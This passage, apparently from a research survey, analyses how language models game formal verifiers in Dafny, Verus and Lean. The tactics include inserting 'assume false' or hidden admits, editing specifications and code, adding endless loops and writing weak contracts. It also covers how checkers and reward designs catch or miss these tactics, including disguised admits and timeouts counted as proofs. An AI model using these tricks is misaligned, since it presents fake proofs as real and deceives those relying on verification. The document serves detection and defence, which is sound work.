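| `external_body` | Verus | the verifier relies on a function's postconditions without checking its body |
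| `axiom` | Verus | the verifier accepts a lemma that has no proof |
| `{:verify false}` | Dafny | the verifier skips the method |

In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) explain that such forms let people declare their assumptions about things the proof doesn't cover, such as the hardware or an external library. For example, nobody can prove in Verus that a computer's clock never runs backwards, so a project that depends on this has to declare it.

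The following Dafny method should return 2n:

```
method Double(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
    ensures s == 2 * n
{
    assume false;
    s := 7;
}
```

The program always returns 7, yet the verifier finds no errors because it checks the postcondition only for executions that satisfy the assumption "false", and none do. The proof is vacuous, like a barrier function's proof when the initial set is empty.

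Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) show in *DafnyBench* how an inserted assumption affects the verification of a binary search. When they left out the loop invariants, Dafny reported two errors. When they also put "assume false" at the top of the method, it reported "3 verified, 0 errors", as it did for the complete proof.

An assumption can also be true and still make the proof worthless. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a function that should report whether every number in a list is below a threshold. The code loops through the list and returns "false" as soon as it finds a number that is too large. The model added an assumption after the loop that every number is below the threshold, instead of writing the loop invariant. The code is correct, but the same assumption would have hidden the error if the loop had skipped the last element.

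### What language models have done

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* describes a project that used language models to write millions of Verus programs as training data. The most common form of cheating was changing the specification. In one example, a model moved a lemma's postconditions into its preconditions, so the lemma required what it should have proved. Adding assumptions was also common.

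One model got past the Verus verifier with an endless loop. It was supposed to write a function that returns, for every position in a list, the largest number up to that position. The model left out the invariants the code needed and put an endless loop just before the return statement. Verus accepted the function because it never returned a value and so could not return a wrong one. Verus has since begun requiring a termination measure for every loop, which rules out this trick. Of the project's 7.7 million verified programs, 6.9 million remained after the move to the new release. The other 0.8 million did not necessarily contain endless loops, because the release also changed the names of built-in libraries.

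The project found that smaller models were especially prone to cheating and that cheating increased when nobody filtered the training data. It increased because programs accepted in one round train the model that writes the next round's programs, so each accepted cheat becomes an example to imitate. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models by reinforcement learning, therefore gives no reward to a candidate that contains an assumption or modifies the original code.

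Sampling many answers per task makes the problem worse. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* counts a task as solved if any of 100 answers verifies, or any of 600 when the model may also debug its attempts, on the grounds that Verus has no false positives. That claim holds only after a filter has removed the cheats. If a model cheated independently in 1% of its answers, the chance of at least one cheat would be 63% in 100 answers and 99.8% in 600.

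Models have also edited the code they were asked to annotate. Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026), in *DafnyPro*, show a loop that rearranges an array X around a value p:

```
b := a + 1;
while (b < n) {
    if (X[b] <= p) { swap X[a] and X[b]; a := a + 1; }
    b := b + 1;
}
```

The model proposed the invariant a ≤ b ≤ n. This fails if a equals n at the start, because b is then n + 1. The correct invariant allows b = n + 1 in that one case. The model changed the program's first line to "b := a" instead of correcting the invariant. For the array [5, 1] with a = 0, n = 2 and p = 5, the original program produces [1, 5] and ends with a = 1, while the edited version leaves [5, 1] and ends with a = 2.

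Nobody seems to have published how often models insert assumptions or edit programs when writing proofs. Banerjee and colleagues write that cheating inflated earlier results, but they don't say by how much. DafnyBench counts a solution as a failure if it contains "assume false" or "{:verify false}", but doesn't report how many did.

### Comparing the program before and after

DafnyBench accepts a solution if it verifies, keeps all the original preconditions and postconditions, and uses neither of those two forms. The edited loop above would satisfy these rules, and so would "assume 1 == 2" if a checker looked only for the words "assume false". A model could also keep the contract's text and change a definition that the contract uses. For example, the binary search requires "sorted(a)", so if the model redefined "sorted" to be false for every array, the precondition could never hold and any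 code would pass.

Later checkers compare syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code without its spacing or comments. The procedure has four steps:

1. Parse the original file and the model's file.
2. Remove the annotations that the model is allowed to add.
3. Compare what remains, function by function, and reject any difference.
4. Search the whole file for newly added assumptions.

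The second step needs a real parser. DafnyBench's preparation script removed annotations with ad hoc rules and sometimes deleted only the first line of a multi-line invariant. Banerjee and colleagues found that 70 of its 782 programs did not compile as a result. Repairing them raised the share of verified programs by 3.6 and 4.0 percentage points for the two models they tested.

Checkers differ in what they compare. The published algorithm in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* requires a fingerprint of each function's specification to stay the same, but it does not compare the code. Strelbytska and colleagues use lynette, which compares contracts, executable code and the definitions that contracts refer to. It allows new proof items and new definitions but no deletions.

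The fourth step matters because lynette ignores the bodies of proofs so that a model can prove lemmas however it likes, which means an "admit" inside a proof would pass. Strelbytska and colleagues added a check that rejects any form from the table above if it appears in the model's file but not in the original. The check can't ban these forms entirely, because the original may use them legitimately for a library. Comparing only their total number would not be enough either, since a model could replace a trusted fact about a library with an assumption of its own.

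A model can disguise an assumption by importing "admit" under another name, such as "shh", or by putting "assume(false)" inside a macro, a shorthand that the compiler expands into code. The word "admit" or "assume" still appears in the import line or the macro's definition, so a search of the whole file finds it.

No single comparison catches all the tricks described so far:

| Trick | Compare contracts only | Compare contracts, code and definitions | Reject new assumptions |
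|---|---|---|---|
| postcondition moved into the precondition | caught | caught | missed |
| first line of the loop changed | missed | caught | missed |
| endless loop before the return statement | missed | caught | missed |
| "sorted" redefined as false | missed | caught | missed |
| "admit" inside a proof | missed | missed | caught |

A filter can also reject valid proofs. The list of forbidden forms in *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* includes "assert(false)". Verus must prove this statement like any other assertion, and proofs by contradiction use it to show that a case can't occur.

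### Taking only the proof from the model

Another approach is to accept only the body of the missing proof from the model and insert it into the original file. Strelbytska and colleagues' test program did this for 11 language models on 40 tasks, then ran Verus on the result. The models therefore could not edit the problem, but they could still put an "admit" into the proof, so the researchers checked for that separately.

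*Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) reports that AI agents sometimes tried to cheat in proof assistants too. Its safeguards for Lean and Rocq (the new name of Coq) check that the start of the file, which contains the imports and the theorem's statement, is unchanged. They forbid new axioms, unfinished proofs and additional imports, because an import can hide a redefinition. They then recompile the file alone in a clean directory and run a command that lists every axiom the theorem depends on. The list is more reliable than a text search because it includes axioms that the proof uses indirectly through other lemmas.

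An agent that can run commands might also tamper with the checker or its records. Strelbytska and colleagues point out that an agent with administrator rights could add its own proof to the main version of the project without passing any check. They therefore use separate user accounts for the proof-writing agent, the reviewing agent and the checking scripts. Only the scripts' account can accept a proof, and it records each verdict in a signed log that the proof-writing agent can read but not change.

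### Proving a candidate before assuming it

Assumptions have a legitimate use inside a proof. A verifier that can't prove a property directly may succeed when it assumes a loop invariant. Wei and colleagues ensure soundness with a prove-then-use rule, under which the system relies on an invariant only after proving it without assuming it. An ordinary "assert" statement in Dafny works the same way, because the verifier proves the stated fact before using it in what follows.

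The system runs one query on the candidate q and another on the target property with q assumed, and it reports the target as proved only if both succeed. Assuming q makes the program stop as soon as it reaches the top of the loop in a state that violates q. Suppose the loop that should compute 2n adds 3 to s in each iteration instead of 2, and the model proposes "s = 2i". For any n above 0, the first iteration gives s = 3 and i = 1, which violates the candidate, so the program in the second query stops before it can return a wrong answer. For n = 0 the answer is correct. The second query therefore succeeds although the program is wrong, but the first query fails, so the system records the attempt as inconclusive.

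The rule is sound because an assumption can only remove executions. If q holds in every execution, assuming it removes none, so a property proved under the assumption holds for the original program. A refutation doesn't require a proof of q, because any execution that violates the target under the assumption is also an execution of the original program. With the candidate "i ≤ n", which is true of the faulty loop, the second query finds that n = 1 gives s = 3, which immediately refutes the target.

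When there are several candidates, the order in which the verifier proves them matters. If the verifier assumes "false" at the top of the loop, it can prove anything there, including a second copy of "false", which then "proves" the first. Each candidate may therefore rely only on candidates that the verifier has already proved. Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by asking the model for one candidate per program.

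The rule also requires that checking a candidate doesn't change what the program does. In C, the language of the test programs, a single equals sign assigns a value. Suppose n is at least 1 and the program meant to compute 2n wrongly starts with s = 1, so it returns 2n + 1. If a model proposes the candidate "(s = 2*i) >= 0", evaluating it sets s to 2i each time, and the result is never negative (ignoring overflow). Both queries succeed, but only because the candidate has corrected the program that the verifier checks.

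Before running the verifier, Wei and colleagues therefore reject any candidate that contains "++", "--", a single "=" or a compound assignment such as "+=". They don't report whether any model proposed such a candidate. Forbidding these operators doesn't by itself exclude a call to a function that changes a global variable, so a list of permitted expressions would be safer.

### Assumptions that people declare openly

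Human experts use assumptions too, usually as placeholders for proofs they have not written yet. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) verified doubly linked lists in Verus. Each element in such a list points to both its neighbours, so a single change can affect the correctness of the whole structure. Their first version, written by hand, had 9 assumptions and 3 unproved lemmas. The next had 6 and 2, but it covered only 4 operations instead of 8, so the lower numbers don't by themselves show progress.

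They then worked with Anthropic's model Claude on a version covering all the list's public operations. It began with 75 assumptions. New lemmas and stronger conditions removed 17 of them, a change in how the proof recorded intermediate facts removed 44, and direct arguments removed 3. Verus reported "45 verified, 0 errors" with the remaining 11 still in place, all of which concerned the same unproved link between the chain of pointers and the abstract list.

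Disclosure separates this from cheating, since Verus treats declared and hidden assumptions identically. Antoneac and colleagues state how many assumptions remain and what they cover, and they don't call the result a complete proof. A declared assumption can still be wrong. One unproved lemma in the first version concerns deletion, which should make the list one element shorter. If such a lemma left out the condition that the element is in the list, it would be false, and the verifier could use it to prove other false claims.

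They also wrote instructions for AI agents and tested them on three list implementations. Every run targeted the same property, that the chain of pointers is valid:

| Implementation | Model | Assumptions | Unproved lemmas or functions | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array with indices | Codex 5.2 | 46 | 0 | 612 |
| Array with indices | Claude 4.6 | 18 | 1 | 1,122 |
| Array with indices | Claude 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 2,259 |
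| Array with indices | Claude 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1,539 |
| Rust's standard list | Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 485 |
| SlotMap library | Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 762 |

A tool that counted only "assume" statements would give the last four runs the same perfect score. But in the run on Rust's standard list, the model assumed without proof that all the pointer operations were correct, so the proof could not reveal a bug in the list itself. The 18-assumption run has a similar weakness, because the one function it left unchecked connects neighbouring elements.

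### What the checks miss

Even if a checker rejects new assumptions, a model can still derive "false" when the original file contains two trusted library contracts that contradict each other.

Lean allows subtler tricks. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, test agents on 43 software projects in which the agent writes both the code and the proofs. They copy only the permitted regions into a fresh project and reject any proof that depends on an unapproved axiom. Two kinds of trick can still pass these checks:

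- An agent can define a function by choice, as "some value that satisfies the specification", and prove the specification from that definition. It can then attach an instruction that makes the compiler run different code. The proof is about the definition, while users run code that nobody has verified.
- In Lean, the meaning of a symbol such as "≤" for a given data type comes from a separate declaration. If an agent supplies a declaration under which "≤" always holds, a theorem can become trivial without any change to its text.

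Ye and colleagues look for such tricks with a rule-based detector and a language-model judge. Neither is guaranteed to find them all.

Checking that a model left the original statement unchanged doesn't show that the statement was right. The contract may be too weak from the start, as in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), where a model earned full reward without writing the intended algorithm. The check also doesn't help if a script misreads the verifier's output and counts a proof with gaps as complete.

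When a language model writes the statement as well as the proof, it can insert an assumption before any comparison begins. Strelbytska and colleagues had a model translate specifications of distributed systems into Verus, where an added precondition would make the theorem weaker than the original. For the 40 tasks in their test set, they checked that the translated assumptions matched those in the source. They could not require this match in general, because some source specifications depend on unwritten assumptions. They write that deciding which additions are fair is still difficult.

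## Specifications too weak to express the intended property

A contract can be too weak even if nobody has tampered with it. The verifier then correctly proves that the program meets the contract, but some incorrect programs would meet it too.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, give an example from VeriEquivBench, a collection of Dafny programs with contracts. A method receives the heights of a ladder's rungs and the longest step a climber can take. It should return the smallest number of rungs to add so that the climber can get from the floor to the top. With rungs at heights 3 and 10 and a longest step of 4, the answer is 1, because one extra rung is enough to divide the gap of 7. The method computes this correctly, but its only postcondition is

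```
ensures result >= 0
```

A method whose whole body is `result := 0` also verifies, as does one that always returns a million. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a longest step of 1, the original method returns 462 and the first replacement returns 0.

The non-emptiness queries described earlier would not find this problem, because valid inputs exist and the postcondition does exclude negative results. Dafny uses only a method's contract when it checks code that calls the method, so the weak contract would also prevent anyone from proving that a program using this method builds a climbable ladder.

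Silva and colleagues call a contract weak if it allows two different outputs for the same valid input. By that definition, 3,323 of the 3,910 verified methods they examined in two benchmarks (85%) had weak contracts. Not all of these are mistakes, since a method that looks up an item in a list may be allowed to return any position where the item occurs.

Large verified systems have had the same problem. Silva and colleagues recount an earlier study of IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny. IronFleet's implementation carried out each client request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. When the researchers in the earlier study disabled the code that discards repeated requests, the system still verified.

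### A model trained on Dafny's verdict

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* used such contracts as training data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model. The model trained on 618 programming tasks and was tested on 265 others. Each task consisted of an English description, a Dafny contract and an empty method body. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and nothing if it changed the contract or contained "assume false".

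The average reward on the test tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 training steps. An answer that compiled but did not verify earned 0.1, so between 53% and 58% of the answers must have verified. By step 500 the reward had risen to 0.752 on the training tasks but fallen to 0.539 on the test tasks.

The study logged the model's answers to five test tasks, which included two shortcuts. In a task about packing cowbells into boxes, the contract required only a nonnegative result, and the model returned 0. In a task about the area of a farm, the contract required the result to equal `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)`. The file already defined this helper function as ab − a − b + 1, so the model called it.

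Only the cowbell answer is a wrong program with a valid proof. The farm program is correct if the formula is, although writing the program taught the model nothing about deriving the formula. The proof would not reveal a mistake in the formula. If the helper lacked the "+ 1", the program would return 11 instead of 12 for a 5-by-4 farm and still verify.

The study then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate tasks for how faithful the contract was to the description, how much of the solution it gave away and how hard the task was. This filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks from a wider collection. In a new training run on these tasks, the test reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Because compiling earns 0.1, the final figure is compatible with no verified programs. The drop from the earlier run probably overstates how much of that run's reward came from weak contracts, because the filter also removed easy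 tasks.

### When the model writes the contract

A model that writes its own contract can write a weak one. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) gave models Dafny programs without their contracts and annotations and trained them to write both. At first they rewarded the models only for output that compiled and verified, and the models learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove and to add ones that hold for any program, such as "500 <= 5000".

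One program finds the letter "p" in an n-by-n grid. A model trained on this reward wrote a contract that required only that both coordinates of the answer be at least −1 and less than n, so a program that always returned (−1, −1) would satisfy it.

*SpecRL* trains models on the same task and gives zero reward to vacuous contracts such as "ensures true" and "requires false". Otherwise, a contract earns 0.05 if the answer contains a usable file, another 0.15 if it compiles, 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 for excluding wrong outputs. Without the penalty, "ensures true" would earn 0.50, while a serious attempt that failed to verify would earn 0.20, so the model would learn to write vacuous contracts. The penalty applies only to recognizably empty contracts, so it misses "result >= 0", which excludes some outputs.

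### Why training finds the gaps

All three projects use variants of GRPO, which samples several answers to the same task and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose the contract is "result >= 0", and one of eight answers returns 0 while the other seven don't compile. The average score is 0.125, so the update makes returning 0 more likely, and more groups then include it. Once all eight answers return 0, they all score 1, and nothing pushes the model towards the real algorithm.

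Sampling from a fixed model can also produce constant answers, but training makes them more frequent. Training probably also favours shortcuts over real solutions, because a shortcut such as returning 0 works on every task with a similar contract, whereas an algorithm usually solves only one.

The best evidence comes from Yan and colleagues, who report results for the same models before and after reinforcement learning. They compared each contract with a reference contract for the same program:

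| Model and training | Verified | Verified and at least as strong as the reference | Share of verified contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, before | 33.6% | 18.0% | 54% |
| 0.5 billion, rewarded for verifying | 92.8% | 20.7% | 22% |
| 0.5 billion, also rewarded for strength | 65.8% | 30.1% | 46% |
| 14 billion parameters, before | 62.9% | 34.2% | 54% |
| 14 billion, rewarded for verifying | 92.6% | 37.3% | 40% |
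| 14 billion, also rewarded for strength | 85.9% | 55.3% | 64% |

For the smaller model, training on the verifier's verdict raised the share of verified contracts by 59 percentage points but raised the share that matched the reference by less than 3 points. Adding a reward for stronger contracts reversed much of this effect, so the problem was what the reward measured, not reinforcement learning itself.

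The evidence from the other two projects is weaker. In the study with the cowbell task, the logged answers became shorter and more alike during training, but five tasks are too few to give a rate, and nobody counted how often the untrained model returned constants. In *SpecRL*, removing the reward for excluding wrong outputs modestly reduced the share of wrong outputs that the contracts excluded, from 22.2% to 19.1%.

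### Proving that a contract is at least as strong as a reference

The reward for strength in the table depends on a proof. A new contract counts as at least as strong as the reference if Dafny can prove two implications:

- the reference's precondition implies the new precondition, so the new contract covers at least the same inputs;
- for those inputs, the new postcondition implies the reference's postcondition.

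Neither implication is enough on its own. The precondition "requires false" fails the first because it covers no inputs. The postcondition "ensures false" satisfies the second because "false" implies everything, but no program can meet that postcondition for a valid input, so ordinary verification fails.

This check is only as good as the reference. Yan and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the references and kept those that Dafny verified, so the references can be weak in the same way as the contracts they are used to evaluate.

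*SpecRL* gives the example of a method, `findItem`, that reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference contract requires only that the item be in the list if the method returns "true", so a program that always returned "false" would meet it. A model trained with the implication check added a requirement that the method return "true" if the item is first in the list. The new contract was provably stronger than the reference and earned full reward, although it still allowed the method to miss an item anywhere else in the list.

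The check can also reject a contract for reasons other than weakness. Yan and colleagues examined 115 failures of a model trained with the check. They classed 60 contracts as weak, 51 as unverifiable and 4 as trivial, but in some of the 60 the comparison had failed to parse.

### Testing a contract against wrong programs

Tests can expose a weak contract without comparing it to a reference. *SpecRL* runs the program on a few inputs, changes the outputs to wrong ones and checks whether the contract rejects them. Of eight wrong outputs for `findItem`, the reference contract rejected two, the contract from the implication check rejected five, and a contract requiring "true" exactly when the item is in the list rejected all eight. The test-based reward therefore kept rising after the implication check could no longer reward a stronger contract.

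A contract that rejects every output, including correct ones, passes all these tests, so the tests are useful only alongside verification. When *SpecRL* dropped the reward for verifying, the contracts rejected more wrong outputs (29.4%), but fewer contracts verified than before reinforcement learning.

*MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) makes small edits to a program, such as deleting a statement or replacing "<" with "<=", and runs the verifier again. If the edited program still verifies, the contract may be too weak. One method in the paper should return all the elements that two arrays have in common. Its contract required every returned element to be in both arrays, but did not require every common element to be returned. Without the `if` block that collects the common elements, the method always returned an empty list and still verified.

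An edit to a program can survive verification because the contract is too weak or because the edit doesn't change what the program does. Amaral and colleagues ran their tool on 794 programs, examined 284 surviving edits by hand, and found five weak contracts.

Silva and colleagues remove this uncertainty by also searching for an input on which the two programs give different outputs. The edited program and the input prove that the contract is weak, and anyone can check them by running Dafny. To prove that a contract is not weak, their tool writes a method that calls the original twice with the same input and must return equal results. Dafny checks these calls using only the original's contract, so it can prove the results equal only if the contract allows a single output. The tool settled 91.3% of the 3,910 methods automatically, and the researchers supplied certificates for the rest.

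*SpecRL* uses only about 12 tests per program, so a weak contract may still pass them all. It also excludes programs whose contracts cannot be executed.

All these methods also treat the existing program as correct, a limitation that more tests would not remove. If a bug made the ladder program always return 0, *SpecRL* would reward contracts that exclude every other answer. The contract "result == 0" would then be certified as strong, because it allows exactly one output.

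Independently written tests can help reveal specifications that are too weak. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained a model to fix reported problems in Python projects. For each problem, the model wrote a patch and a program that captured the required behaviour. It had to prove the program correct against a contract it could not change. At the start of training, 76.1% of the programs verified, while 59.6% of the patches passed the projects' own tests, which the model never saw. So in at least 16.5% of cases, the proof succeeded and the patch failed. Weak contracts may explain some of these mismatches, but so may differences between the patch and the verified program, because the verifier never examined the patch.

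### Human review

Only a person, or a program that interprets ordinary language, can compare a contract with what someone wanted. People make mistakes at this too. In Dafny-Synthesis, one of the benchmarks that Silva and colleagues examined, human annotators had labelled the contracts of 218 methods as strong or weak. The certificates contradicted 20 of the labels, and 19 of the 20 were weak contracts labelled strong. In the single-method files of VeriEquivBench, 70.2% of the contracts labelled strong turned out to be weak, including the one for the ladder.

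*Re:Form* includes a grid-search contract with a gap that is easy to miss. Yan and colleagues present the contract as strictly stronger than the reference, which requires the answer to be the position of a "p". The new contract requires the grid to contain no "p" if both coordinates are −1, and the position to hold one if neither is −1. As printed, it places no condition on an answer with exactly one coordinate of −1, so a program that always returned (−1, 0) would meet it but violate the reference.

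A proof assistant doesn't remove the need for this review. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) uses language models to translate a coding task's description and its tests into Lean separately, and then tries to prove that no program can satisfy both. Lean checks the proof but not whether the translations are faithful. The researchers audited 60 of these proofs by hand and judged 52 to be faithful.

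Reviewers can judge an example more easily than a formula. To see that "result >= 0" is too weak, a reader has to think of the wrong programs it permits. It is easier to see that 0, which the formula allows, is the wrong answer for a ladder whose only rung is at height 463 when the longest step is 1.

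## Timeouts, unknown answers and misread output counted as success

A pipeline with a faithful specification and a sound verifier can still accept a false claim if it misreads the verifier's result. A script usually runs the verifier, reads its output and decides whether to accept the certificate. The script can only accept or reject, but a verifier has at least three possible answers: proved, refuted and unknown. The verifier can also run out of time, crash or fail to parse its input.

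### From three answers to two

Suppose `check` searches for a state that violates a certificate's condition and returns "sat", "unsat" or "unknown":

```
result = check(violation)
if result == "sat":
    reject
else:
    accept
```

This script correctly accepts on "unsat", but it also accepts on "unknown" and on an empty result left by a solver crash. Accepting only if the result equals "unsat" fixes this, because any outcome the programmer didn't foresee then leads to rejection.

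It is easy to count an unfinished check as a success in a synthesis loop, because the list of counterexamples is empty both when none exist and when the solver stopped before finding one. A loop that can stop on a proof or at a time limit must therefore record which occurred.

A script that searches the output for a phrase can also accept an unverified file. Dafny ends a run with a summary such as "3 verified, 0 errors". If it runs out of time on a method, it adds "1 time out" to that line, but the number of errors can still be 0, so a script that looks for "0 errors" accepts the file. The script also accepts a file with 10 errors, because "10 errors" contains "0 errors".

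Some solvers print a message when they can't parse a line, then continue to the next. If the line was one constraint in a query, the rest of the query is easier to satisfy, so the solver may report a spurious counterexample but can't wrongly return "unsat". Losing a whole query is worse, because if the pipeline sends one query per condition and one fails to parse, that condition goes unchecked, and a script that looks only for "sat" won't detect the failure.

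### Three conditions in one query

A script can read every answer correctly and still accept a wrong certificate because its query is wrong. *Loop Invariant Generation* (Bharti, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's reasoning models to propose loop invariants and the SMT solver Z3 to check them. The script printed in its introduction asserts the negations of the start, preservation and exit conditions, then runs a single check. Because a solver must satisfy all assertions in a query together, Z3 searches for values that violate all three conditions at once. The invariant "true" never violates the start condition, so the answer is always "unsat" and the script would accept "true" for every program.

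The actual code probably doesn't do this. The paper later describes checking each condition separately, and one of its examples is a candidate that passed the first two checks and failed the third, a result the single query could not have shown. There, the model repaired its invariant by adding i ≥ 1 and i ≤ size + 1. Together these imply that size is at least 0, so the repaired invariant holds at the start only if the program excludes negative sizes. The description of the example doesn't mention this restriction.

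Bharti and colleagues (2025) report verified invariants for all 133 programs in the Code2Inv benchmark. *CLN2INV* (Ryan, Wong and colleagues, 2019) had excluded nine of the benchmark's programs because some permitted inputs lead to a violation of the postcondition. No invariant can meet all three conditions for such a program, since meeting them would prove the postcondition. Either the 2025 pipeline accepted up to nine false claims, or its copy of the benchmark differed. The latter is plausible because *Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies* (2022) also reports solving every program in its copy, which had 132. Running the nine programs on the offending inputs would show which explanation is correct.

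Bharti and colleagues gave each query five seconds but don't say what their script did when a query timed out. They describe accepting an invariant only after three "unsat" answers, and a script that follows this rule literally would not count a timeout as success.

### Unfinished pieces in branch and bound

A verifier that splits a problem into pieces has to combine many answers into one. Take the two-neuron network g from the first section and the claim that g(x) is at least 0.2 for every x ≥ 0. The claim is false, because g(0) is about 0.179. After a few splits, the verifier has these bounds:

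| Range of x | Guaranteed lower bound on g | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.120 | unfinished |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.356 | proved |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.576 | proved |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.765 | proved |
| 1 and above | 0.5 | proved |

If time runs out now, four of the five pieces have a proof and none has produced a counterexample. A program that returns "holds" whenever no counterexample has been found would then report a proof even though the fifth piece is unproved. The same thing can happen without a time limit. If a worker process runs out of memory and its piece disappears from the queue, the queue ends up empty, just as it would after a complete search.

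Comparing the number of proofs with the number of pieces catches both faults. Four cuts produce five pieces, which require five proofs, but here there are only four. Ordinary testing may miss these faults, as Zhou and colleagues found when they deliberately made two verifiers skip pieces.

### What timeouts do to a score

The verification competition gives no points for a timeout, but people who report their own results choose their own rule. Ladner and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark built from six image classifiers. For each one, α,β-CROWN tried to settle 10,000 robustness claims, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per claim. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000. Two of the classifiers work on CIFAR-10 photographs in which each pixel may change by up to 2/255:

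| | Smaller network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Classified correctly | 83.54% | 85.37% |
| Proved robust | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| Timed out | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| Proved robust or timed out | 72.62% | 74.61% |
| Proved robust, as a share of settled claims | 70.69% | 70.36% |

The smaller network leads by 5.76 percentage points if only proofs count, but the wider one leads by 1.99 points if timeouts count as successes. Leaving the timeouts out of the total is less cautious than it looks. It shrinks the smaller network's lead to 0.33 points because it amounts to assuming that unsettled claims are true as often as settled ones.

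It is not known which network is more robust. The share of claims that are true lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the smaller network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one. Assuming the same fraction of timed-out claims is true for both networks, the wider one is more robust only if that fraction exceeds 74%.

Counting timeouts as successes also rewards a network for being hard to verify. If the learner is trained on the verifier's verdicts, it could raise its reward by proposing certificates that make the solver time out.

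*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence about what such training does. It describes a small language model trained to explain the decisions of access-control policies, which allow or block a request. The policies are simple enough to enumerate, so an exact verifier could score every explanation alongside the flawed verifier used for training. One flawed verifier rewarded explanations whose reasons were sufficient for the decision and did not penalize irrelevant reasons. After 150 training steps, the model scored 0.940 on this verifier, while its exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to cite more features, in one case eight where three determined the decision. Training on the exact score instead raised that score to 0.871 on average.

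At the same rate of ranking mistakes, verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as verifiers that scored too low. The direction of this difference was replicated, but its size remains uncertain. None of these verifiers timed out, so the study applies to timeouts only by analogy. But a script that counts a timeout as a success also scores too high, and a learner can easily write a formula too complicated for the solver.

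### A missed warning in Lean

Lean lets people write `sorry` in place of a proof they haven't finished. The file still compiles, with a warning that the declaration uses `sorry`, so a script that looks only for errors counts the unfinished proof as complete.

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, studied whether language models prove more theorems when they see their own failed attempts. Their script screened for Lean's warning that a proof uses "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, but the first version evidently didn't recognize the warning because Lean printed the word in backquotes. When they re-examined 3,197 passes with a corrected screen, 224 (7%) became failures.

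Of the 224 errors, 141 came from single retries in which the model saw neither its failed proof nor an error message, and only 7 came from prompts that included the failed proof. The faulty screen had therefore mostly inflated the results for starting afresh, the baseline for judging repair. The correction moved the comparison slightly towards repair, but repair still showed no advantage. Li and Li also had to resume eleven longer runs that had stopped early at an invalid success.

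The correction was also incomplete, because the script that selected passes for re-examination looked for a field name that some record files didn't use, and it skipped those files. Li and Li then reran all 7,217 remaining passes through Lean, and every one passed again. A text search of these proofs found one `sorry`, in a branch that Lean had tried and discarded. That proof was valid, so rejecting every file that contains the word would have wrongly excluded it.

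Lean's `apply?` command searches its library for a lemma that fits the current goal. People use it while writing a proof, but leaving it in the finished version has the same effect as `sorry`. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that in Lean versions before 4.20.0, a bug could suppress the warning Lean normally prints for `sorry`, so Lean reported success for a theorem that its trusted core had not properly checked. A script that searched Lean's output for the warning would miss these cases. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. *LeanTree* (2025), which forbids `apply?` by default, suggests that the model's smaller version may have beaten the larger one on some problems because it had learned to exploit the command.

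*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) shows how to expose such a proof. A model had written a chain of commands that fell back on `apply?` when the others failed. The proof compiled, and a checking server's search for the word "sorry" found nothing. But Lean's list of the axioms behind the theorem included `sorryAx`, which stands in for a missing proof. Without the `apply?` branch, the proof no longer compiled.

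### Designs that keep "unknown" separate

There are few documented cases of a timeout being counted as a proof, and no paper or erratum on tools for barrier functions, Lyapunov functions or loop invariants seems to describe one. The lack of reports is weak evidence that the error is rare, because the fix takes one line and programmers have little reason to write about it.

Several published designs explicitly rule out this error. *Lemur* (2023), in which a language model proposes loop invariants, counts a suggestion as failed if the verifier times out while checking whether it implies the goal. This is safe, but it may reject some good invariants. Wei and colleagues record such attempts as "inconclusive" instead.

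Counting every other outcome as a failure protects soundness but can distort measurements. In Li and Li's study, 30 theorem statements used a notation that the current version of Lean's library no longer parses. All 6,360 attempts on them failed with the same parse error, whatever the model wrote. The study had included these problems because no model solved them in screening, which made them look difficult. A separate verdict for broken queries would have revealed the parsing problem immediately.

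Cao and colleagues return a "sat" answer to the language model as a counterexample and send conditions that the solvers leave unsettled to Lean. Conditions that the solvers can't express go straight to Lean.

The 21 conditions that the solvers left unsettled were all true, but this does not justify counting such answers as proofs. All 21 came from certificates that the system eventually verified, so none could have been false. Any false condition that timed out would belong to a candidate that was never verified, and the count excludes those candidates.

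*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) also treats "unsat" answers with caution. Its modified version of Z3 records a justification for each step behind the answer. Where Z3 can't yet justify a step, it records an explicit hole, which always fails the check.

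## Independent re-checking of accepted results

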